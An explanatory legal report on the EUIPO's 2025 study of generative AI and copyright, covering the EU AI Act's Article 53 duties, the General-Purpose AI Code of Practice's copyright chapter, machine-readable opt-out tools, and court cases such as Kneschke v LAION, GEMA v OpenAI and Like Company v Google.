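# The EUIPO's 2025 Study on Generative AI and Copyright, and the EU AI Act's Copyright Duties for General-Purpose AI Models

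## The EUIPO study and the copyright duties in Article 53

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text, images, sound and video, much of it under copyright. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive sets the conditions under which developers may copy protected works to analyse them by computer. The 2024 AI Act adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

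On 12 May 2025, less than three months before those duties took effect, the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) published a 435-page study, *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which companies may choose to sign, and the European Commission's form for the training summary (the Template) spell out the duties for providers. Both came out in July, so the study cannot serve as a commentary on either. It is useful because it records in detail the tools and practices that rightsholders and developers had when the duties were about to begin.

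### Who wrote the study, and how

The EUIPO is the agency that registers trade marks and designs for the whole EU. It hosts the European Observatory on Infringements of Intellectual Property Rights, a network of public and private experts that commissioned the study. A team from the University of Turin Law School and the Nexa Center for Internet & Society at the Polytechnic of Turin wrote it. The Nexa Center lists Maurizio Borghi as project lead, Bryan Khan and Riccardo Raso as researchers, and Marco Ricolfi and Antonio Vetrò as scientific advisers.

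The research ran from September 2024 to March 2025. The team read academic articles, industry white papers and institutional reports, along with technology blogs and press coverage, because the market was changing faster than journals could cover it. It used this reading to prepare questions for 30 interviews with AI companies, suppliers of technical tools, rightsholders from various content sectors, and public organisations. Each interviewee received a tailored questionnaire beforehand and a written follow-up afterwards. The team also presented preliminary findings to experts from the Observatory at two workshops, in December 2024 and March 2025.

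Thirty interviews across four groups are limited evidence of what "stakeholders" think. The team also generalised and anonymised the answers to protect business secrets, so when EUIPO reports a consensus, readers cannot tell how many model providers shared it. The descriptions of technical tools are easier to trust because anyone can check them against the tools' documentation.

The EUIPO study states that nothing in it implies a particular interpretation of any legal provision, which is a matter for the competent courts. It also does not endorse the technical measures it describes or imply that those it omits are unimportant. A provider therefore gains no legal protection by adopting a tool that the study describes favourably, and a rightsholder cannot rely on the study to show that an opt-out is valid.

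### The text and data mining exception

Copyright gives rightsholders control over copying, and it is almost impossible for a developer to assemble a training set without making copies. EU law has an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive allows anyone to use this exception, including commercial AI developers.

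The developer must first have lawful access to the work, for example because it is freely available online or because the developer has paid for a subscription. The developer may then copy the work for mining without asking or paying, unless the rightsholder has opted out under Article 4(3). The opt-out must be express, come from the rightsholder, and take an appropriate form, which for content on the open web includes machine-readable means. After a valid opt-out, the developer needs the rightsholder's authorisation, such as a licence, to mine the work.

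Rightsholders must therefore act first, because their silence counts as permission. Even an opt-out does not bind research organisations, which Article 3 of the Directive allows to mine works for scientific purposes if they have lawful access. EUIPO reports a concern about "data laundering", in which researchers build a dataset under Article 3 and a commercial developer that would have had to respect opt-outs then trains on it.

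All of this assumes that training a generative model is a form of TDM. Most of the legal scholars the Turin team surveyed think it is, although they do not extend the exception to the model's output. They argue that because the AI Act requires providers to respect opt-outs from Article 4, Article 4 must be capable of covering what providers do. Dornis and Stober (2024) disagree, arguing that training processes more of a work than the exception was meant to cover.

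In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer sued the non-profit LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building a dataset of more than five billion image-text pairs. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. In remarks that were not necessary to that result, it also rejected the argument that the TDM exception should be read narrowly because a dataset would later be used to train AI.

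The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over how Article 4 is interpreted. In a reply to Parliament, the Commission noted that a case on the question, C-250/25, was still pending (European Parliament, 2026). If the Court ruled that training fell outside the exception, providers could no longer treat the absence of an opt-out as permission, and they would need a licence or another exception for every protected work. The Commission added that it was preparing a review of the Directive, so the rule itself may also change.

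### What Article 53 requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text in force as at 27 July 2026. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU law on "copyright and related rights". The policy must "in particular" identify and comply with opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Opt-outs are therefore the leading example of what the policy must cover, but it must address EU copyright law as a whole. The Turin researchers infer from the verbs "identify" and "comply with" that a provider must find opt-outs in whatever form the rightsholder has properly chosen, and that the Act does not make providers responsible for designing the opt-out system.

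Point (d) requires the provider to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The phrase "sufficiently detailed" is a compromise. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, the summary should help rightsholders enforce their rights, but information about training data can be a trade secret.

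The recitals say, too, that these duties apply wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker copyright rules. Scholars disagree about how far this reaches, and EUIPO sets out three positions without choosing between them:

- On a minimalist reading, mining outside the EU is not an act under the Directive at all, because copyright law stops at the border.
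- An intermediate proposal would apply the duty according to whether the scraped content sat on servers in the EU.
- On a maximalist reading, a model must comply with the Directive's TDM rules before anyone may lawfully place it on the EU market, even if all the training happened elsewhere.

Whether a company that trains its models outside Europe must respect European opt-outs depends on whether the first or the last reading applies.

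Article 53 also leaves gaps in who has to comply. It applies to providers of models, so an independent organisation that only compiles datasets doesn't have to produce a policy or a summary, even though its choices may determine whose works end up in a model. A company that trains a model purely for internal use may also fall outside the rules. The Turin researchers observe that rightsholders may then have no way under Article 53 to find out whether their works were used to train that model.

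Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from points (a) and (b), which require technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. Points (c) and (d) still apply, so someone who releases a model under a free and open-source licence still needs a copyright policy and has to publish the summary. The study's passage on open source mentions only the summary as a remaining duty, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the policy is optional. The recital quoted in the same passage supports the opposite reading, because it says that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal how the provider ensured compliance with copyright law.

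### Three ways to show compliance

Article 53(4) gives providers three ways to prove that they meet these duties, which differ in legal weight. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body draws up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

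Signing the Code therefore helps a provider prove compliance but does not give it a safe harbour. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this explicit when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to its recitals, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and confer no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

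### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | The EUIPO publishes the study |
| 10 July 2025 | The Code appears |
| 24 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Template |
| 2 August 2025 | The Article 53 duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The study's text confirms the order of the first three entries. In the section on the AI Act, the Turin team writes that work on the Code "is underway" and that the AI Office "is developing a template" for the summary. The team could say that the Code ought to contain a section on copyright policies, but they had no final wording to assess.

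The sequence of events also does not show that the study influenced what came next. EUIPO describes its work as complementing that of the AI Office, which suggests contact between the two bodies but does not prove influence. In its *General FAQ* on the Template, the European Commission credits its own consultation, which drew more than 430 responses between 30 July and 18 September 2024. That consultation closed in the same month that the Turin team began its research.

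The Digital Omnibus moved several dates in the AI Act, including those for the main rules on high-risk AI systems, which it postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Article 53, the start date for the general-purpose chapter, or the transitional rule for older models in Article 111(3). In December 2026, a provider whose model reached the market in 2024 therefore still has about eight months to publish its summary, while the provider of a model from autumn 2025 has been required to publish one since release.

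### Fines and enforcement

For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them. The original *Article 113* applied the general-purpose chapter from 2 August 2025 but delayed Article 101, the provision on fines, until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus did not change Article 101 either.

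These powers concern the duties in the AI Act, so a photographer or publisher who wants damages for unlawful copying still has to sue under copyright law in a national court, as the claimant in the LAION case did. The AI Office takes complaints through three tools, one for the public, one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on someone else's model. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that companies in the last group may use their tool to object to a provider's copyright policy. Any person or company that suspects a breach within the AI Office's exclusive remit can use the public tool, so it should be open to rightsholders.

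The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The trade publication GRIP reported more than 30 recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) linked the requests to incidents during the summer that had drawn attention to the risks of AI, so copyright does not seem to have been the trigger. But copyright was within their scope. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, and one of those chapters is on copyright. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a finding that any provider had breached either copyright duty.

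## The copyright policy and the Code of Practice

Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy but does not list what it must contain. The copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by the legal scholars Peukert and Castets-Renard, sets out five measures for this, covering the policy document (1.1), lawful access to websites (1.2), opt-outs (1.3), infringing output (1.4) and complaints (1.5).

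The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the copyright duty. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were also missing from the list. All of these companies still need a copyright policy for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, because that duty comes from the Act.

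### The policy document and complaints

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory describes its policy in a single document that incorporates the Code's measures. It must keep the document up to date, apply it to every general-purpose model it places on the EU market, and make particular people or teams responsible for it.

A provider does not have to publish its copyright policy. The Code only "encourages" signatories to publish a summary, so a company can keep every commitment in the chapter without rightsholders ever seeing its policy. *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, calls this a missed opportunity. COMMUNIA followed the Code through all its drafts and reports that the early ones contained commitments to public transparency, which the third draft replaced with arrangements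 between providers and individual rightsholders.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to publish information about their crawlers and the steps they take to respect opt-outs, and to let rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes. COMMUNIA therefore overstates the change when it writes that the final version dropped all public disclosure commitments. Signatories can keep the rest of the policy private, including who is responsible for it and how they check data obtained from others.

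Under Measure 1.5, signatories commit to name an electronic contact point for rightsholders and to accept complaints from them or their representatives, including collecting societies. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but they can disregard any that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat a complaint they have already answered. The Code sets no deadline in days and does not oblige a signatory to remove a work from its training data or pay for it.

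A complaint must also be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" and concern a breach of the Code's commitments. A photographer who suspects that a crawler ignored an opt-out may find it hard to substantiate a complaint without access to the company's records.

### Paywalls and pirate sites

The TDM exception applies only to works that the developer can lawfully access. Measure 1.2 turns this condition into two rules for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Signatories commit not to circumvent effective technical protections, such as paywalls and subscription barriers. They also commit to exclude from crawling websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

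Because the commitment relies on official lists, a developer does not have to judge millions of websites itself, but the commitment does not cover a pirate library until a European authority has acted against it. Both rules concern crawling by the signatory or on its behalf, so they do not cover a dataset that another organisation compiled independently.

Earlier drafts would have required signatories to carry out due diligence on third-party datasets. According to COMMUNIA, the working group's Chair told a plenary session that the drafters were considering dropping these obligations because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. The final version omits them. Peukert and Castets-Renard state in Measure 1.3 that copyright law still applies to such data. A signatory that trains on someone else's collection of scraped books may therefore infringe copyright without breaking any of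 the Code's rules on crawling.

### What following the Code proves

STM (2025), a trade association for academic publishers, notes in its analysis of the chapter that the AI Office and the AI Board confirmed the Code's adequacy as a voluntary tool. They were assessing the text of the Code. To determine whether a particular company keeps its promises, the AI Office must look at what the company does, because a signatory could write an excellent policy that its engineers ignore. This is why the Code's stated objectives warn that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

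A publisher can sue a signatory that has followed every measure in the Code, and the court will apply copyright law. EU copyright rules are mostly directives, which each member state writes into its own law and the courts interpret. A voluntary code cannot change those laws or settle their meaning. Peukert and Castets-Renard therefore leave signatories responsible for checking their policies against national law before they copy anything in a member state, and warn that signatories may be liable if they don't.

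Rightsholders and COMMUNIA won one significant change during the drafting. The Chair had insisted that, because no other international standard existed, the Code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a website. Signatories would only have had to make their best efforts to comply with other opt-outs. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders objected that robots.txt works badly for music and film, which reach the public largely through other companies' platforms. The final text also commits signatories to respect other machine-readable opt-outs once a standards body has adopted them or they are widely adopted and generally agreed on.

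### Whether the exception covers training

The Code's rules on crawling and the Act's duty to respect opt-outs matter most if the TDM exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers AI training. Most of the legal scholars in the EUIPO study infer from the duty that the exception does cover training, because if Article 4 gave providers no permission, rightsholders would have nothing to withdraw by opting out.

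This is good evidence of what the legislators believed in 2024, but it does not prove that they read the 2019 directive correctly. The duty would also still have some effect if Article 4 did not cover training itself, because the exception might cover the collecting, cleaning and sorting of text that developers do beforehand. The Code takes no position on whether training is a form of text and data mining. Its measures on crawling apply to data collected for text and data mining "and the training" of models.

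Dornis and Stober, whose objection the study also records, think the exception does not cover generative training. In their view, text and data mining extracts information from works, such as facts and correlations. Because a generative model has to produce new sentences or images, it also learns from how an author has expressed that information, and copyright protects that expression.

The Court of Justice now has advice on the point in a pending case, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). A Hungarian company that runs several web portals claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company relies on a related right that gives press publishers control over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the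 articles. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who gives independent advice to the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers both training questions inadmissible because they are hypothetical. He reasons that nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

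Szpunar (2026) answers the questions anyway, for completeness, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. He accepts that training involves copying protected works, but concludes from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that the TDM exception generally permits this copying. He then applies the "three-step test", which requires an exception to copyright to be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests. He finds that the exception passes all three steps when it covers AI training. Most of the scholars in the EUIPO study support this result, though Dornis and Stober argue against it.

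According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar attaches two conditions to the exception. Developers must respect opt-outs and have lawful access, so they may not bypass technical protections or take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. The access condition is stricter than Measure 1.2, because a shadow library can be obviously illegal before any European authority lists it. A signatory that crawled an unlisted library of this kind could comply with the Code and still fall outside the exception.

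The opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet given judgment. AFP's *IA* (2026) reported on the day of the opinion that a ruling was expected within about six months and that the judges usually follow such advice. If they follow all of it here, they will decline to answer the training questions, and Szpunar's view that the exception covers training will remain influential but will not become law. He also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions would be only provisional.

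The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious because the facts of the case were unclear. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) criticises the opinion's economic reasoning. Schrepel counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and he says no competition authority has found this. His criticism matters for the whole opt-out system, because a right to refuse brings in no licence fees if the publisher is too weak to negotiate.

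The Court may have other chances to decide. Hungarian courts have referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*, as the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais notes in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026).

### Training outside the EU

Many of the largest models come from companies outside Europe. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, asks whether a company may release a model in the EU if it trained the model abroad and complied fully with a local copyright law that differs from Europe's. Under the minimalist reading in the EUIPO study, it may. Under the intermediate reading, the answer depends on where the scraped servers were located, and under the maximalist reading, the training must have met the Directive's TDM rules.

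Recital 106 of the AI Act supports the maximalist reading because it extends the policy duty to mining outside the EU, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) says the minimalist reading would allow the regulatory arbitrage that the recital is meant to prevent. The intermediate reading does not fit the recital much better, because it would make the duty depend on where servers are located, which the recital does not mention.

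But a recital only helps to interpret a law. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals lack the legal force of articles and that Article 53 contains nothing about training abroad. The article requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and copyright law normally applies only within its own territory. A company that did all its copying in the United States could argue that it had complied with EU copyright law because that law never applied to the copying. The maximalist reading is right only if Article 53 creates a separate condition for selling models in the EU, one that applies even where nobody has infringed copyright there. The recital suggests that the legislators wanted such a condition, but they did not write it into the article.

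Szpunar's opinion does not settle the dispute. He discusses whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU, but only in the hypothetical part of the opinion. That question is also narrower than the one about Article 53, since the Act could in principle impose a condition on selling models that copyright law does not.

The dispute matters less for signatories of the Code, because Measure 1.1 covers every general-purpose model they place on the EU market and the rules on crawling have no geographical limit. A signatory that trains in California has promised to respect European paywalls and opt-outs there too, whichever reading is correct. Companies that have not signed have the most to gain from the minimalist reading.

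### Memorised works and infringing output

A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data almost word for word. Engineers call this memorisation, and the risk rises when the same text appears many times in the data. The EUIPO study discusses memorisation alongside output filters, which check an answer before it reaches the user and block material that matches a protected work too closely. A filter can stop the user from seeing a copied passage, but the model can still produce it.

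Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They choose the safeguards themselves, so filters are not compulsory. They also commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms of service. Providers of open-source models, whose licences cannot contain such a ban, instead warn users in the documentation. The measure applies whether the signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

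This wording took four drafts. According to COMMUNIA, the first draft contained measures aimed at downstream products, and both AI companies and civil society groups criticised those measures. COMMUNIA feared that they would in effect require output filters and so endanger fundamental rights. A filter based on similarity cannot easily distinguish an unlawful copy from a lawful quotation or parody. The second draft moved the duty from products to models but still targeted similar output. The third targeted memorisation instead, which COMMUNIA welcomed. The drafters then dropped that approach too, and the Chair explained that memorisation was a technical term with no legal definition.

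On 11 November 2025, four months after the Code appeared, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German collecting society for music, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. GEMA had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and that users are responsible for what they ask the chatbot to produce. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics in a form that counts as a copy under copyright law, and that the chatbot's answers also infringed copyright. It accepted that the TDM exception can cover copying to prepare training data, but did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model. The judgment was open to appeal.

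If higher courts agree with the Munich judges, a signatory could follow Measure 1.4 fully and still infringe copyright, because a safeguard that stops a chatbot from outputting a song's lyrics does not remove the copy inside the model. The ruling is compatible with Szpunar's general view of training, since a court can accept that training is usually lawful and still object when a model retains a whole text.

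Measure 1.4 also leaves out answers produced with retrieval-augmented generation, which are central to *Like Company*. With this technique, Gemini can search the web while it answers a question and base its reply on the articles it finds. The Code's technical safeguards concern the reproduction of "training content", which need not include articles that a chatbot looks up after training.

Szpunar advises the Court of Justice of the European Union to concentrate on these answers. According to the Court's summary of his view, a chatbot may repeat the facts in a news article. It may infringe the publisher's right, however, if it gained access to the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer follows the wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original. He considers the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if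 it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. If the Court agrees, a company's safeguards would help to decide whether it is liable.

Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to this use. But Like Company's only example does not appear to meet his test. It was a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini had added a pool, with dimensions, that the article never mentioned.

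## Finding and honouring opt-outs

Before a provider can respect an opt-out, its software has to find it, often among billions of files. The EUIPO study compares three legal and eight technical ways of expressing an opt-out. None of them can stop a crawler, so developers have to set up their own crawlers and data cleaning to look for opt-outs and follow them.

The Turin team judged the tools on seventeen criteria. Some of these, such as whether a tool can also label AI-generated output, have little to do with Article 53. The ones that matter most for a provider that has to "identify and comply with" opt-outs are:

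- what the opt-out is attached to, and whether it survives when someone copies or edits the file;
- whether it can refuse some uses, such as AI training, and allow others;
- whether anyone checks that it comes from the rightsholder, as Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive requires;
- whether it reaches works that are already in a dataset;
- how hard it is to detect at scale, and how many people already use it.

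### Declarations, licences and website terms

The simplest way to opt out is to make a public statement. Penguin Random House prints one on the copyright page of its books. Sony Music published one online and wrote to 700 AI and streaming companies. This is easy for rightsholders, but a developer has to learn that the statement exists and work out which works it covers. RightsAndAI, a website launched by the International Confederation of Music Publishers, collects these statements, and the EUIPO study found more than 1,300 entries there. The site lists companies rather than songs, so a developer cannot look up a particular song.

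Rightsholders can also forbid mining in a licence, though this binds only the parties to the contract. Website terms address every visitor, but they cover only the copies on that site, and software has to interpret legal prose in many languages. The model clause from the French publishers' association SNE therefore includes a short tag that software can detect.

A company's legal statements and its technical signals do not always match. Concord Music's declaration reserves all the company's songs, recordings and artwork against scraping and AI training. In April 2025, however, its robots.txt file blocked only an administrative folder, so a crawler that read only that file would have found no opt-out.

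### Technical tools

Location-based opt-out tools apply to a web address. Asset-based tools apply to the work itself, wherever it appears, through either data embedded in the file or a fingerprint, which is a code that software computes from the content and looks up in a registry.

| Tool | Attached to | Can distinguish between uses | Reaches works already collected | Position in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
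| robots.txt | Web address | No | No | On 83% of websites in 2024, mostly for search engines |
| TDMRep | Web address or e-book file | Only through a linked policy | No | Used by publishers in several European countries |
| C2PA | File | Yes | No | Common as proof of origin; no data on opt-outs |
| ai.txt | Web address | No | No | Respected by Stability AI and Hugging Face |
| Do Not Train Registry | Web address | No | Yes | Respected by Stability AI and Hugging Face |
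| JPEG Trust | File | Yes | No | In development |
| TDM·AI (Liccium) | Fingerprint | Yes | Yes | In development |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Fingerprint | Possible through linked terms | Yes | Pilot project |

TDMRep, which European book publishers initiated in 2020, lets a website reserve text and data mining rights by setting a value to 1, or leave them unreserved by setting it to 0. The site can also link to licensing terms. In March 2025, about 24% of 442 French media and publishing websites used TDMRep. A site's owner can change the setting at any time, but the change affects only that site, and the owner may not hold the rights to the site's content.

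C2PA puts a cryptographically signed statement, which can include an opt-out, inside a picture, video or sound file. Anyone can detect tampering, but a social network that strips the metadata also removes the opt-out. The signature identifies the signer but doesn't prove that they own the work.

A fingerprint is a code computed from the file itself, so anyone who has the file can compute it again even if the metadata has been stripped. The company Liccium builds on an ISO standard for such codes. They still match after small edits but fail on heavily cropped or rotated pictures. Developers would have to compute a code for every file they hold and search the registry for near matches, which is far more work than reading one text file per website.

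The tools can also contradict each other. For example, a photograph's metadata may permit mining while the page that displays the photo forbids it. The EUIPO suggests that a hierarchy may emerge, giving more weight to specific signals that come directly from the rightsholder, but no such rule exists yet.

### Why robots.txt is a stopgap

EUIPO reports a consensus among stakeholders that robots.txt is a temporary solution. It dates from the mid-1990s, when websites needed a way to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. In the file, a website names crawlers and lists the addresses each should avoid. In February 2025, nearly a quarter of the thousand most popular websites used it to exclude crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot.

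Crawlers follow a site's robots.txt file voluntarily, and some disguise themselves as human visitors. A site also has to know a crawler's name to block it specifically, and no rule requires a company to announce the name before it starts collecting data. In a case about the news service HowardsHome, an Amsterdam court found no valid opt-out because the claimant's file named several AI crawlers but not the defendant's.

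A site can use robots.txt to turn away all crawlers, but this also shuts out search engines. The format has no way to allow indexing and refuse training when one crawler does both. Website managers control the file, so a songwriter whose lyrics appear on someone else's site cannot edit it.

### What signatories promise to obey

The Code still puts robots.txt first. Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow the file as defined in RFC 9309, a 2022 specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They also commit to following later versions if the IETF demonstrates that AI providers and content providers can implement them.

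Other machine-readable protocols count if an international or European standards organisation has adopted them. Otherwise, they must be state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders, and "generally agreed" in discussions that the EU facilitates between rightsholders, AI providers and others.

TDMRep is a specification from a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group, not a W3C standard, so it probably needs the EU agreement. JPEG Trust could qualify without that agreement, because its developers planned to release it as an ISO standard in 2026. The IETF is working on AI-Pref, a vocabulary for stating AI preferences in robots.txt and elsewhere. A presentation on TDMRep to the W3C (2025) argues that Measure 1.3 refers indirectly to both TDMRep and AI-Pref.

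Article 53 does not list such conditions. The Turin team reads it as requiring a provider to find an opt-out in whatever valid form the rightsholder chose, which could include a declaration like Concord's. Peukert and Castets-Renard allow for this, since Measure 1.3 does not affect the right to opt out in any appropriate manner. A signatory can therefore comply with the Code and still mine a work whose owner has validly opted out.

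The Code's narrower commitment is easier to keep and to check, because developers can program a crawler to follow a fixed set of signals but not to find every opt-out announced in a press release. When a crawler misses an opt-out, the rightsholder has to discover the copying and sue.

Measure 1.3 gives "asset-based or location-based metadata" as examples of other protocols, which resembles the study's classification. The drafters cannot have taken this wording from the published study, because the same phrase is in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Peukert and Castets-Renard presented in March 2025, two months before the study came out.

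### One photograph, three copies

A photographer can use robots.txt to keep AI crawlers away from a picture on her own website. A signatory's crawler must not collect that copy if the file excludes that crawler by name or excludes all crawlers.

A fan then reposts the picture on a blog that has no restrictions. The photographer's robots.txt file has no effect there. An opt-out embedded in the picture, for example in C2PA data or in the data-mining field of the photo metadata standard from IPTC, a news media standards body, could stay with the copy if the blog's software keeps the metadata. Even then, signatories' promise to read the opt-out applies only if the protocol meets the Code's conditions. A registered fingerprint could identify the picture even without metadata, but Measure 1.3 does not by itself require anyone to consult a fingerprint registry.

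Next, another organisation copies the picture from the blog into a dataset, and the signatory trains on that dataset. Measure 1.3 does not cover this copy, because the other organisation was not crawling for the signatory. Under the third draft, signatories would have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the dataset's crawler had followed robots.txt. That would not have helped the photographer either, because the blog had no restriction for the crawler to break.

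Only a tool that applies to works already collected could find the copy in the dataset. The Do Not Train Registry uses web addresses, so the photographer would need to find the blog and register the picture's address on that blog. TDM·AI could match the picture itself, if the signatory chose to check.

Some datasets, including LAION-5B, contain only links. A signatory that uses one has to download the pictures itself, so Measure 1.3 arguably applies after all. EUIPO warns that software working through a list of links may skip the robots.txt check that crawlers normally make. The company Spawning designed its ai.txt file for this situation, and developers are meant to check it just before they download each file.

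The photographer may still have a copyright claim over the later copies, because the TDM exception requires lawful access and the fan had no permission to repost. But Szpunar excludes sources that are obviously illegal, and a crawler may not detect anything illegal about an ordinary blog.

### Whether plain language is machine-readable

For content on the open web, an opt-out has to be machine-readable. The directive's recitals give a website's terms and conditions as an example, although these are written for people to read. *Kneschke v LAION* raised the question of whether an opt-out written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. Kneschke's photograph was on a photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

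The Hamburg Regional Court remarked in its 2024 ruling that terms in natural language are probably machine-readable, though the ruling did not depend on this point. The judges cited the AI Act's phrase "state-of-the-art technologies", which in their view includes AI that can understand text. They also thought that the agency could reserve the rights on the photographer's behalf.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed the photographer's appeal on 10 December 2025. It read the terms more strictly than the lower court had, holding that the reservation was ineffective because nothing showed that technology available in 2021, when LAION made its copy, could process such a text automatically. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

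González Otero's *AI and copyright* describes the problem as a move from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable". Software can open almost any text, but a crawler must be able to use the text to decide whether to copy. Under the appeal ruling, whether an opt-out counts depends on the technology of the time, so the same sentence in a website's terms might count against a developer who copied the picture in 2026, when language models can easily interpret such terms.

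National laws also differ. According to the SNE's model clause, French rules expressly allow opt-outs through website terms. Italy left the words "machine-readable" out of its version of Article 4. Until the Court of Justice rules on what makes an opt-out valid, rightsholders are safest using both plain language and a technical signal.

### The Commission's list of accepted protocols

The EU-level discussions that Measure 1.3 calls for began with a consultation. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* gives its dates as 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. The Commission's consultation text, reproduced in Open Future's (2026) response, builds on the study's findings about technical tools. The Commission planned to use those findings and the consultation responses to produce a first list of machine-readable protocols.

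The EUIPO supports the process. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* describes the list as covering protocols that signatories "and other providers" must respect. Providers that have not signed the Code have made no promise under Measure 1.3, so any such duty on them would have to come from Article 53 itself.

CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. A workshop followed on 2 June 2026, and the Commission published a summary within about a week, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026).

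CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata alongside robots.txt and TDMRep. It argues that this metadata has carried rights information with pictures for more than 20 years and that accepting standards that already work would avoid delay.

Technology companies prefer to rely on robots.txt. Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, called it "robust and universal" in September 2026. The blog also described the Commission's plan to reach agreement after two workshops as extremely ambitious, and noted that participants of all kinds had disagreed at the first. Rightsholders and tool suppliers interviewed for the EUIPO study suspected that technology companies prefer robots.txt because other tools would cost AI developers more to implement.

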